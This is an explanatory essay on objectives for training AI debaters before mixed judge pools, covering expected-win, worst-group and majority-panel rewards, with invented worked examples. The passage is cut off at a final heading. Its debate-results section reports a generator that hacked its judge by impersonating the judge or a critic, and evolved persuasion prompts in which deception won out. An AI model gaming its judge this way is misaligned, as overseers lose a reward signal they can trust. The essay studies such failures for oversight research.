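# Expected-win and worst-group objectives for training AI debaters across judge pools

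## How debaters are trained, and what changes with many judges

Debate is a method for training AI systems in which two language models argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Training then makes arguments like the winner's more likely. Researchers study debate mostly as a tool for scalable oversight, which means supervising models whose work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. They hope a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still tell which of two capable debaters has the better case.

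Debate experiments usually train or select debaters against a single judge. But the trainer could also draw the judge for each debate from a judge pool, a set of real or simulated people. If members of the pool differ in their values or politics, an argument that wins some of them over may put others off. The trainer then has to decide what to maximize, such as the average win rate over the whole pool or the win rate among the judges with whom the debater does worst. These objectives can favor different debaters even when the questions, judges and starting model are the same.

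### The debate procedure

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

In that version the agents choose their answers, and may choose the same one. Several later experiments changed this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned the two models opposing answers, one right and one wrong. A debater in this sense is a model that learns to persuade a judge to pick its assigned answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, Khan and colleagues ran each match twice, swapping sides, and averaged the results.

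The judge's verdict trains the debater through reinforcement learning. The model produces a speech, the speech receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make speeches with higher rewards more probable. In debate, the reward is either the verdict, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. The opponent is usually a copy of the same model (self-play), so it improves as the debater does. The alternative is a fixed opponent, which the trainer never updates, so it can serve as a constant standard of comparison.

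Left to itself, this process can drift toward text that scores well with the judge and is otherwise useless. Trainers commonly restrain it with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In its standard form, training then maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has moved from the second. A large β keeps the debater close to where it began. A small one gives it more room to chase the verdict.

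Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give a concrete case. Whenever it was the turn of the debater they were training, they sampled two speeches instead of one and played both branches out to the end of the debate. The judge's confidence at each ending supplied the reward, and a speech's value was the average over the endings that followed it. With two turns per debate this produced three pairs of rival speeches. Training then pushed the model toward the better speech in each pair, harder where the gap in value was larger, with β set at 0.5. (The algorithm was a variant of direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between outputs and is simpler to run than full reinforcement learning.)

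### Results with a single judge

The early results come from reading comprehension tasks, in which the debaters can read a short story and the judge, who cannot, must answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. Khan and colleagues sampled several candidate arguments and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive, without training any weights. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 48% without debaters, while human judges reached 88% and 60%. Arnesen and colleagues trained the debater's weights through self-play. The finished debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play training, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Judge accuracy did not improve when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

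More recent work trains debaters with full reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether debate limits reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors so that its reward rises while its work gets worse. One model played both the generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and the critic, which argued against the solution. Unlike in debates with assigned answers, the generator chose its own answer and the critic only attacked it. The judge, a weaker model with frozen weights, voted eight times on each debate. The generator's reward was the fraction r of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r.

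Without a critic, the generator hacked the judge. Partway through training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and accuracy fell while reward climbed. With a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on its persistence. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because in preliminary runs without a cap it won almost every debate by being verbose. They think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

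It is less clear how much self-play contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled solutions and critiques. Selecting solutions against a fixed critic worked about as well as selecting both solutions and critiques. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment used few questions, updated no weights, and acknowledges that optimizing the critic might start to help only when solutions are optimized more heavily.

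In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic tasks improved reward labels only where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone. They decline to extend the result to fuzzier domains without further tests. Their condition is hard even to state for questions of value, because people don't agree on what it would mean for the critic to classify answers correctly.

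### Why the choice of judge matters on questions of value

Every result above relies on an answer key, which the experimenters hide from the judge and use afterwards to check whether the judge was fooled. Having a right answer also makes different judges more likely to agree, and they often do. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), a study of benchmark questions with known answers, put the same four debaters before seven model judges, and six of the seven ranked the debaters identically. Arnesen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between their debaters' win rates under the judge used in training and under a second judge. Both figures are limited evidence, because four debaters of very different ability are easy to rank and both of Arnesen's judges were OpenAI models. Still, on questions like these, a debater that learns to win before one judge has mostly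 learned to win before others.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows a limit of this. Two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Any judge who follows this exchange should reach the same conclusion about the passport. But a judge who likes the cold would have preferred Alaska, and no further fact about Bali would show that judge to be mistaken. This is no problem for a single traveler, whose own taste is the standard. But when judges from a politically mixed pool are asked how high a tax should be, or what the law on abortion should permit, no one person's taste settles the question.

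*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which two models, one with an empiricist outlook and one with a supernaturalist outlook, debated whether free will exists. Each model's starting beliefs stayed the same, and only the adjudicator changed, weighing logic alone, duty-based ethics alone, or both equally. Over ten runs per setting, the debaters' final beliefs shifted with the adjudicator, so the same general arguments led to different outcomes under different values. But the weights were designed to have such an effect, and there was only one topic, so the experiment doesn't show how much real groups of people differ.

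A better judge might fix this for some tasks. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, held out from training, as a stand-in for the truth on fuzzy tasks. That seems reasonable for assessing the quality of research, for example. But on a contested moral question, the stronger model also has to weigh the considerations somehow, and a group that weighs them differently has no obvious reason to defer to it.

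Irving and colleagues also propose a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to counter belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Voting reduces the effect of errors that judges make independently of one another. It doesn't remove a leaning that most of the pool shares, and a larger panel makes that leaning more likely to decide the outcome. Irving and colleagues grant that one could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and remain skeptical about complex moral questions.

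This choice also affects the deployed model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that their deployed model gives only its first answer, and that the critic and any rebuttals serve only to make the training signal accurate. If the judges' values have shaped that first answer, the user gets it without seeing the opposing arguments.

### The two objectives

A judge group is a set of judges in the pool who tend to decide alike, perhaps because they share values or a political identity. Its group share, p_g, is the fraction of the pool in that group, and the shares add up to 1. Its group win rate, w_g, is the fraction of debates that the debater wins before judges from the group when it argues each side of every question equally often.

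The group win rate extends a measure that Khan and colleagues defined for one judge. Over N questions, a debater D facing an opponent O before a judge J has the win rate

ω(D, O, J) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[J picks D's answer to question i]

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Exchanging the sides and averaging removes the advantage of having the easier answer, and averaging again over the judges in group g gives w_g.

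Exchanging sides matters more with divided judges than it did with reading comprehension. If a group favors one answer 70% of the time regardless of the arguments, a debater wins 70% of its debates there when defending that answer and 30% when defending the other, which averages to 50%. So a group's preference for an answer does not by itself make a debater look strong or weak. The group's w_g moves away from one half only when the group responds differently to the two debaters' arguments. For the same reason, a debater facing a copy of itself scores 0.50 in every group, provided that speaking order gives neither side an advantage.

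The expected-win objective is to maximize the average of the group win rates, each weighted by its share:

maximize Σ_g p_g · w_g

This sum is the probability that the debater wins before a judge drawn at random from the pool. A trainer who draws judges that way and uses the verdict as the reward is therefore already optimizing this sum, perhaps without realizing that doing so is a choice.

The worst-group objective is to maximize the lowest group win rate:

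maximize min_g w_g

The worst-group objective depends only on the group where the debater's win rate is lowest, whether that group makes up 2% of the pool or 60%. The worst group can change during training and can be the largest one, so the objective does not specifically protect minorities. Drawing judges at random is also no longer enough, because the trainer has to know which group each judge belongs to and needs a procedure that raises the weight on groups where the debater is losing.

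### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. They are there to make the two formulas easy to compare, and no experiment produced them.

A pool has a large group with 80% of the judges and a small group with 20%. The debater can argue in three ways. In the majority appeal, the debater uses values that only the large group holds. In the minority appeal, the debater uses values that only the small group holds. In the common-ground approach, the debater uses only premises that both groups accept.

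Researchers have run an experiment similar to the example, although a real debater does not choose from just three approaches. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions in seven families, among them rationality, authority and emotional appeal. They held tournaments before a model judge and discarded the weaker half of nearly every family in each generation. In one run, the rationality family led until deception overtook it in the last two generations. The instructions were selected for success with one judge, whereas the example has two groups of judges that rank the approaches differently.

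| Debater's approach | Opponent's approach | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | Common ground | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Minority appeal | Common ground | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Common ground | Common ground | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Majority appeal | Minority appeal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Any approach has a win rate of 0.50 against itself in both groups, and the win rate for a reversed matchup is 1 minus the original. For example, the majority appeal's win rate against common ground is 0.60 before the large group and 0.30 before the small one, so common ground's win rates against the majority appeal are 0.40 and 0.70.

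Suppose the opponent argues from common ground. Under the expected-win objective, the best reply is the majority appeal, whose average win rate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54. Compared with common ground, it gains 10 points in the large group and loses 20 in the small one. Weighted by group share, the gain adds 0.08 to the average and the loss subtracts 0.04. Under the worst-group objective, the best reply is common ground, whose lowest win rate is 0.50. The majority and minority appeals do equally badly on this objective, since each has a lowest win rate of 0.30, the majority appeal in the small group and the minority appeal in the large one.

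All of this holds for a common-ground opponent. Group win rates depend on the opponent, so the best reply can change against a different one.

### What kind of evidence exists

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters under both objectives on the same judge pool, so claims about how the objectives compare rely on other evidence. Some claims are derived from the formulas, as in the example, and are only as reliable as the win rates used. Others are based on experiments that applied worst-group training to different kinds of models, such as image classifiers, which don't face an opponent that learns. Measurements on actual debates can show how different judges respond to an argument, but not how a debater would change after thousands of rounds of training on those responses.

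The closest theoretical work is *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which covers worst cases over environments and opposing debaters but not over judge groups. It shows that the debater in the responding role can lose all T rounds in the worst case, whatever strategy it uses. The worst-case standard therefore can't distinguish between strategies. Minimizing regret, the gap between how a debater did and the best it could have done, does give a bound on the number of mistakes. The worst-group objective could have a similar problem to the worst-case standard. If one group of judges gave every available debater the same very low win rate, the objective would score all the debaters the same, including those that did much better with every other group.

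## Expected wins: which judges the average counts

The expected-win objective is simpler to train than the worst-group objective. The trainer draws a random judge for each debate and rewards the winner. A group with 20% of the judges therefore supplies about 20% of the verdicts, and no one has to label judges by group.

But judges who are equally likely to be drawn don't have equal influence on what the debater learns. The debater learns nothing about how to argue from a judge who would have voted the same way whatever it said.

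### Share times responsiveness

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes the simplest training rule, REINFORCE. After each sampled output, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights in the direction that most increases the log-probability of that output, with the step scaled by the reward. Averaged over many samples, these steps follow the gradient of the expected reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is the probability of success.

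With a judge drawn from a pool, the probability of success is Σ_g p_g · w_g, so the average step is

Σ_g p_g · ∇w_g

Here ∇w_g is the gradient of group g's win rate, with the opponent held fixed. It points in the direction of change that raises the debater's win rate in that group fastest, and its length, the group's responsiveness, is the rate of that rise. Each group therefore pulls the debater in its own direction, with a strength equal to its share times its responsiveness. If two groups pull in opposite directions, the debater moves in the direction of the group with the larger product. Ignoring the KL penalty, training can settle only where the pulls cancel.

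Suppose that 10% of a pool is undecided and 90% is committed, and that the debater currently wins half its debates in each group. One change to its arguments would raise its win rate among undecided judges from 0.50 to 0.90, which adds 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 to the average. Another would raise its win rate among committed judges from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.027. If the debater can make only one change, the first scores higher under the expected-win objective, even though it affects only a tenth of the judges. The second would score higher only if it raised the win rate among committed judges above about 0.544.

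The committed judges favor an answer regardless of who argues for it, so the debater's win rate with them still averages 0.50 when it argues both sides. Its win rate with undecided judges is also 0.50, so the trainer can't tell from the win rates which group is steering the training.

"Undecided" here must mean open to argument. A judge who flips a coin also gives a win rate of 0.50, but no speech changes those odds, so the judge's responsiveness is zero and the verdicts only add noise.

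*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) supports the same point for judges who never change their minds. It proves that an input contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient when its reward barely varies, whether the average reward is high or low. If we count the judge as part of the input, this applies to any judge whose vote no speech can change. Taking larger steps or using a standard optimizer like Adam doesn't restore these judges' influence, because both rescale the whole batch's gradient and so leave these inputs negligible next to the others.

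The debater must also produce a persuasive speech at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. Davis and Recht make the general point that fine-tuning on successes doesn't improve a model that never succeeds. If an unfamiliar line of argument would win over a group of judges, that group has little influence on training until the debater happens to try it. Responsiveness therefore depends on the current debater as well as on the judges.

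### Swing voters

Economists reached a similar result by studying elections. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) models two parties that compete by promising transfers to groups of voters, where the transfers must add up to zero. Voters care about their own consumption and about other things, such as ideology, that the parties can't observe exactly, so a party can only estimate the probability that a given promise will win a given vote. Each party maximizes its expected vote margin, which is equivalent to maximizing its expected votes when nobody abstains.

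In equilibrium, an extra unit of money per head must gain a party the same number of expected votes per head in every group. Otherwise the party could take money from a group where it gains few votes and spend it where it would gain more. The gain from one voter is v′(c) · f(0), where v′(c) is how much the voter values a little more consumption and f(0) is the probability density at the point of indifference, or roughly how likely a small promise is to tip the vote.

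If all voters value consumption alike and groups differ only in how strongly they lean toward one party, both parties promise the most to the groups with the weakest leanings. Lindbeck and Weibull give a case in which low-income groups lean toward one party and high-income groups toward the other. The parties compete for the middle-income voters, who end up with the highest net income.

In the logit version of their model, responsiveness falls quickly as leanings strengthen. If a voter chooses the preferred side with probability q, the density is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for an evenly split voter, 0.09 for one who leans 90% to one side and about 0.01 for one who leans 99%. If debate judges behave this way, they could easily produce the figures in the example above. An argument strong enough to raise the win rate among undecided judges from 0.50 to 0.90 would raise it from 0.50 to only 0.53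 among judges who vote for their preferred answer slightly more than 99% of the time.

The analogy holds for the objective but not for the budget. Like a party in this model, the debater maximizes a sum of probabilities and gains most from people who are close to changing their vote. But a party pays more to give every member of a larger group an extra dollar, so group size cancels out of Lindbeck and Weibull's condition. In debate, an argument uses the same amount of the debater's budget however many judges accept it, so group share matters, and a group's large size can make up for its low responsiveness.

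The closest equivalent to a budget in debate is the length of the speech, because words about one group's concerns take up room that could go to another's. But unlike a transfer, a premise that attracts one group may repel another, even when the speech has room for both groups' concerns.

I am more cautious about applying the model's equilibrium, in which both parties promise the same transfers, to debate training. That equilibrium exists only if the parties are sufficiently uncertain about voters' leanings. If the parties knew those leanings exactly, and no voter leaned either way, either party could beat any proposal by taking a little from one voter and sharing it among all the others. Debate training might also have no stable end point, so it is safer to use the model only to understand which judges influence a debater most at a given moment.

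When Lindbeck and Weibull let voters abstain if they see little difference between the parties, the most favored groups can be those with moderately strong leanings, who are deciding whether to vote at all. A trainer who let judges decline to give a verdict could similarly change which judges count.

The expected-win objective adds up everyone's verdicts, but this gives it only a weak utilitarian defense. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, electoral competition maximizes the sum of voters' utilities if the parties see the same distribution of leanings in every group. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, warns against reading much into the word "utilitarian" in such results. The model puts different people's utilities on a common scale by assuming that everyone is equally likely to be unbiased, and that assumption has no special moral basis. The result also does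 not apply to a pool where some groups are more committed than others.

### How the algorithm can change the weights

Instead of the plain rule used so far, many trainers use GRPO. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Davis and Recht show that with rewards of 1 or 0, many samples and no other adjustment, this amounts to maximizing 2 · arcsin(√w), where w is the probability of success on the prompt. The gradient for each prompt is then its plain gradient divided by √(w(1 − w)).

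The effect of this division on a judge pool depends on when the trainer draws the judge. If each sampled speech gets a fresh judge, the divisor depends on the win probability over the whole pool, so on any given question it scales every group's influence by the same factor. But if all the speeches in a comparison go to the same judge, the judge is effectively part of the prompt. The algorithm then divides by a smaller number for judges who vote lopsidedly, which gives them more weight.

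For judges who follow the logit model, we can calculate how much this offsets their low responsiveness. The table shows a judge's pull relative to that of an evenly split judge, when the same judge hears every speech in the comparison. The last column uses a variant that Davis and Recht also discuss, which divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation and approximately maximizes the log-odds of success.

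| How often the judge votes for the preferred answer | Plain rule | GRPO | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Under GRPO, a judge who leans 99% toward one answer has five times the relative pull that the plain rule would give. Dividing by the variance instead removes the effect of the leaning entirely in this idealized model. In practice, the speeches in a small sample will often all win or all lose before such a judge, and comparing them then provides no training signal.

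Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to the plain probability. They point out that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them, which is to answer every question correctly. This argument applies only if the model can succeed on every prompt at once. When judges disagree, a speech that persuades one may lose another, and changing the weights can change which debater is best. Two trainers could therefore draw judges from the same pool and reward the same verdicts, yet favor different groups because of a normalization step that neither considered a choice about values.

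### Winning a majority is a different goal

A trainer can also have several judges vote on each debate. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their single judge model, which made the reward less noisy. If the votes came from different members of a pool, drawn in proportion to the group shares, their average would likewise estimate the expected-win objective.

Suppose instead that the trainer gives the whole reward to whoever wins the most votes, so that six votes out of eight earn 1 rather than 0.75. This is the majority-panel objective, which trains the debater to maximize its probability of winning more than half the votes. Switching to it can reverse the ranking of two debaters.

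For example, a fixed panel might have four judges from a large group and one from a small group, who vote independently after hearing the debate. One debater focuses on persuading the large group and gives up on the small one, while the other tries to persuade both.

| Debater | Win rate, large group | Win rate, small group | Average | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.560 | 65% |
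| Broad | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.568 | 63% |

The concentrated debater always loses the small-group judge, so it needs at least three of the other four votes for a majority. It has a 0.70 chance of winning each of those votes, so it gets a majority 65% of the time. The broad debater wins slightly more votes on average but gets a majority less often, so it scores higher than the concentrated debater on the expected-win objective and lower on the majority-panel objective.

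*Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization* (Patty, 2004) shows where the difference comes from. When a candidate maximizes expected vote share, the gradient weights every voter's responsiveness equally. When a candidate maximizes the probability of victory, the gradient weights each voter's responsiveness by the probability that their vote is pivotal, meaning that it would make or break a tie. On a panel of five, a judge is pivotal when the other four split two against two. For the concentrated debater, each large-group judge is pivotal 44% of the time and the small-group judge only 26% of the time, so a debater that already neglects the small group has even less reason to try to win it back.

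Lindbeck and Weibull found the same tendency in large electorates. Compared with parties that maximize expected votes, parties that maximize the probability of winning favor supporters of the more popular party. This is because removing one of those supporters from the count leaves the remaining voters more evenly balanced, and so more likely to tie.

Duggan gives a three-voter example in which maximizing expected votes and maximizing the chance of a majority favor different platforms, even though the candidates start from the same position. A candidate can move slightly from the platform that maximizes expected votes, losing some support from one voter and gaining half as much from each of the other two. The expected vote barely falls, but the chance of winning two votes out of three rises above one half. For instance, probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.60 add up to the same 1.5 expected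 votes as three even chances, but give a majority 50.4% of the time.

In elections, Patty finds that the goals "almost always" differ, in the technical sense that a platform satisfying the conditions for maximum vote share also satisfies those for maximum probability of victory only in exceptional cases. Earlier results suggested more agreement. Patty recounts that Aranson, Hinich and Ordeshook proved in 1974 that the goals coincide if errors in forecasting the vote are unrelated to the candidates' strategies, or if the votes follow a multivariate normal distribution. The first assumption is untenable because a vote share or a probability must stay between 0 and 1, and the second allows negative numbers of votes.

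As an important exception, *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters* (Patty, 1999) shows that the goals have the same strict local equilibria at points where each voter is equally likely to choose any candidate. This result doesn't apply to committed judges in self-play, because in any single debate they are much more likely to choose one side than the other. A debater's self-play win rate is still 0.50 in every group because it averages over both sides of the question.

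Enlarging the panel in the same proportions doesn't remove the difference. With 44 judges from the large group and 11 from the small one, a normal approximation gives the concentrated debater a majority about 86% of the time and the broad debater about 85%. The concentrated debater's average lead is slightly smaller, but it varies less because the debater's certain loss in the small group adds no randomness to the total.

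Similar effects appear when parties compete for seats or states. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, finds that maximizing expected seats and maximizing the probability of a legislative majority may lead to qualitatively different behavior. *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* recommends that American presidential candidates spend more in states that have very close races and are likely to decide the Electoral College. Actual campaigns closely resemble these recommendations, which is some evidence that competitors respond to pivot probabilities when the rules reward a majority, though it doesn't show how strongly a debater in training would respond.

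### Drawing the whole panel at random

The two objectives agree more often if the trainer draws every panelist independently from the pool instead of reserving seats for each group. Before the draw, each panelist's probability of voting for a debater equals that debater's average win rate. The chance of winning at least three votes out of five rises with that probability. In the example, the broad debater would win a majority 62.6% of the time and the concentrated debater 61.1%, so the broad debater now scores higher on both objectives.

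This matches a theorem in Patty's *Plurality and Probability of Victory* (2000). With two candidates and no abstention, the goals lead to the same best responses if voters' behavior is identical from the candidates' perspective and the candidates use pure strategies (they don't randomize).

The condition about pure strategies matters for debaters because a language model samples its speeches, so it may argue well in one debate and badly in the next, and its chances also vary with the question. Suppose one debater has a 0.60 chance of winning each vote in every debate. Another wins every vote in half of its debates and has a 0.30 chance per vote in the rest. The second has the higher average win rate, 0.65 against 0.60. But with five independently drawn judges, it wins a majority only 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the first, because the extra votes in its unanimous wins raise its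 average without winning it more debates.

Independent draws therefore guarantee the same ranking only when each debater's chance of winning a vote is the same in every debate. A trainer who wants the expected-win objective can avoid this problem by averaging the panel's votes, because the expected average is the same whether the wins are spread evenly across debates or concentrated in some of them.

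## Worst-group wins: how the training procedure works

A trainer who draws judges at random optimizes for the current pool, but later judges may come from the same groups in different proportions. In the running example, the majority appeal wins 54% of its debates against a common-ground opponent. If the small group grew from 20% to 60% of the judges, that figure would fall to 42%.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for this kind of uncertainty. Ordinary training assumes one distribution of data and optimizes the average over it. In DRO, the trainer specifies a set of distributions the model might face, called the uncertainty set, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them. For a debater, the distributions are possible mixtures of judges.

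A wider set covers more possible changes but makes the model more cautious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very general set can lead to overly pessimistic models, because training then prepares them for implausible distributions. They use group DRO, in which the set contains every mixture of a few known groups and nothing else. If q_g is the weight of group g in a mixture, and the weights add up to 1, the trainer looks for the debater that solves

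maximize min_q Σ_g q_g · w_g

The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the lowest win rate, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. If several groups tie for lowest, any mixture of them is equally bad. Group DRO on a judge pool is therefore the same as the worst-group objective.

A debater whose lowest group win rate is 0.50 will therefore win at least half its debates before any audience drawn from the same groups, in any proportions. This guarantee doesn't cover groups missing from the list or groups whose members change their minds. The worst case equals the lowest group win rate because the set of possible audiences includes each group on its own. If the trainer were sure the small group would never exceed 40% of the judges, the majority appeal's worst case would be 0.48 instead of 0.30.

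### A game between the debater and the group weights

Finding the best debater is harder because changing the debater can change which group is worst. Sagawa and colleagues introduced an online algorithm that updates the model and the group weights in turn. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the weights. In debate, updates to the debater would raise its weighted average win rate, and updates to the weights would lower it. The player that picks the weights only changes how much each group's verdicts count, and is separate from the opposing debater.

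Adapted to debate, each round of training has four steps:

1. Run debates before judges from every group and estimate each group's win rate, w_g.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(−η · w_g), where η is a step size that the trainer sets.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the debater with each group's verdicts weighted by q_g, so that the average step follows Σ_g q_g · ∇w_g.

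(The published algorithms minimize losses, so they multiply by exp(η · loss). If the loss is 1 − w_g, the weights come out the same.)

The last step is the expected-win update with q_g in place of the group share p_g. A group's influence on the debater is now its weight times its responsiveness. A group that no argument can sway still has no influence, but it can take weight away from groups that can be swayed.

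Only differences between win rates affect the weights, because the third step cancels any factor that all the groups share. If the debater's win rate is 0.30 lower in one group than in another and η is 1, each update multiplies the first group's weight relative to the second's by exp(0.30), a 35% increase.

### The running example, step by step

Suppose the opponent always argues from common ground, the trainer knows the win rates exactly, and the debater switches to its best reply after every weight update. The weights start at the group shares, 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 1. The majority appeal is the best reply at first, with win rates of 0.60 in the large group and 0.30 in the small one.

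The first update multiplies the large group's weight by exp(−0.60), giving 0.439, and the small group's weight by exp(−0.30), giving 0.148. Dividing by their total gives 0.748 and 0.252.

| Weight updates | Large group's weight | Small group's weight | Majority appeal, weighted average | Common ground, weighted average | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.540 | 0.500 | Majority appeal |
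| 1 | 0.748 | 0.252 | 0.524 | 0.500 | Majority appeal |
| 2 | 0.687 | 0.313 | 0.506 | 0.500 | Majority appeal |
| 3 | 0.619 | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.500 | Common ground |

The majority appeal's weighted average is 0.60 − 0.30q, where q is the small group's weight. The average drops below 0.50 once q passes one third, which happens at the third update. The debater then switches to common ground, which wins half its debates in each group. From then on, each update multiplies both weights by the same number and the division cancels this out, so the weights stop changing.

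A group's final weight does not measure how badly the debater serves that group. Common ground is the best reply whenever the small group's weight is between one third and two thirds, and where the weight stops within that range depends on η and the starting weights. Soma and colleagues start their algorithms from equal weights, which here would make common ground the best reply immediately, so the weights would never move.

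Fixing the small group's weight at 0.4 would have produced the same debater, but a trainer who doesn't yet know the win rates can't know that 0.4 will work. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), but finding them takes as much work as solving the original problem. Simple guesses can fail. On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, they tried giving every group equal weight. Accuracy in the worst group was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while adaptive weights reached 77.7%. Equal weights did much better on two image tasks, where they came within 6 points of adaptive weights. (Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularization for each method.)

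### Why not train only on the worst group?

A simpler procedure would find the worst group, update the debater only on that group's verdicts, and repeat. In the example, the debater never finds common ground under this procedure. The majority appeal does worst in the small group, so the debater switches to the minority appeal, which works best for that group alone. The large group is now the worst, so the debater switches back. Its win rate in the worst group is 0.30 in every round, and its average over the cycle is only 0.45 in each group.

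The weighted procedure has the same problem if η is too large. With η at 7, one update raises the small group's weight from 0.20 to just above two thirds. At that weight, the minority appeal becomes the best reply, and the next update returns the weight to 0.20. The cycle then repeats indefinitely.

The right step size also depends on how quickly the debater learns. With η at 1, the small group's weight favors common ground from the third update to the sixth. If the debater were still using the majority appeal at the seventh, the weights would favor the minority appeal instead. With η at 0.1, the weight favors common ground from the 24th update to the 69th, which gives the debater much more time to change.

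Real debaters change in small steps, so they would not swing as sharply as in the example. But win rates estimated from a few debates are noisy, so a group may look worst in the latest batch only by chance. An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They say updating the weights gradually is important for both stability and proving convergence.

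More recent work shows that choosing one group at a time can work with enough safeguards. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train on whichever data source has the highest score, a running average of its loss plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus grows while a source goes unused, so the algorithm eventually returns to sources whose estimates are out of date. They report better worst-source results than standard sampling in supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

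In Zang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments with GRPO, the worst source changed about 20 times per 1,000 training steps on average, and between 0 and 32 times in individual experiments. At the average rate, a source stays worst for about 50 steps, which gives a running average some time to identify it. The worst judge group could change more often, because an argument that wins one group may lose another.

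### Drawing judges and updating from single verdicts

The procedure above reweights verdicts, and the correct multiplier depends on how the trainer samples judges. The trainer can sample every group equally often and scale each update by q_g, as in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, or sample groups in proportion to q_g and leave the updates unscaled, as Soma and colleagues do.

A trainer who keeps drawing judges at random from the pool must scale each update by q_g/p_g. With the final weights in the example, this multiplies the effect of a verdict from the small group by 1.9 and one from the large group by 0.77. If the trainer multiplied by q_g alone, group size would count twice, and the small group would supply only 13% of the total weight, less than its share of the pool.

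When each debate has only one judge, the training procedure has to update the weights using a verdict from only one group. Methods for this kind of problem are called "bandit" algorithms, after a gambler who learns only about the slot machine just played. In a version by Soma and colleagues, the algorithm draws one group, observes one loss, and divides that loss by the probability of drawing the group. If a group has a weight of 0.2, a lost debate counts as 5, because the algorithm draws that group only one time in five. On average this gives every group the correct update, but a group with a very small weight supplies few verdicts, and each loss among them causes a large jump in its weight.

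### What the convergence guarantee assumes

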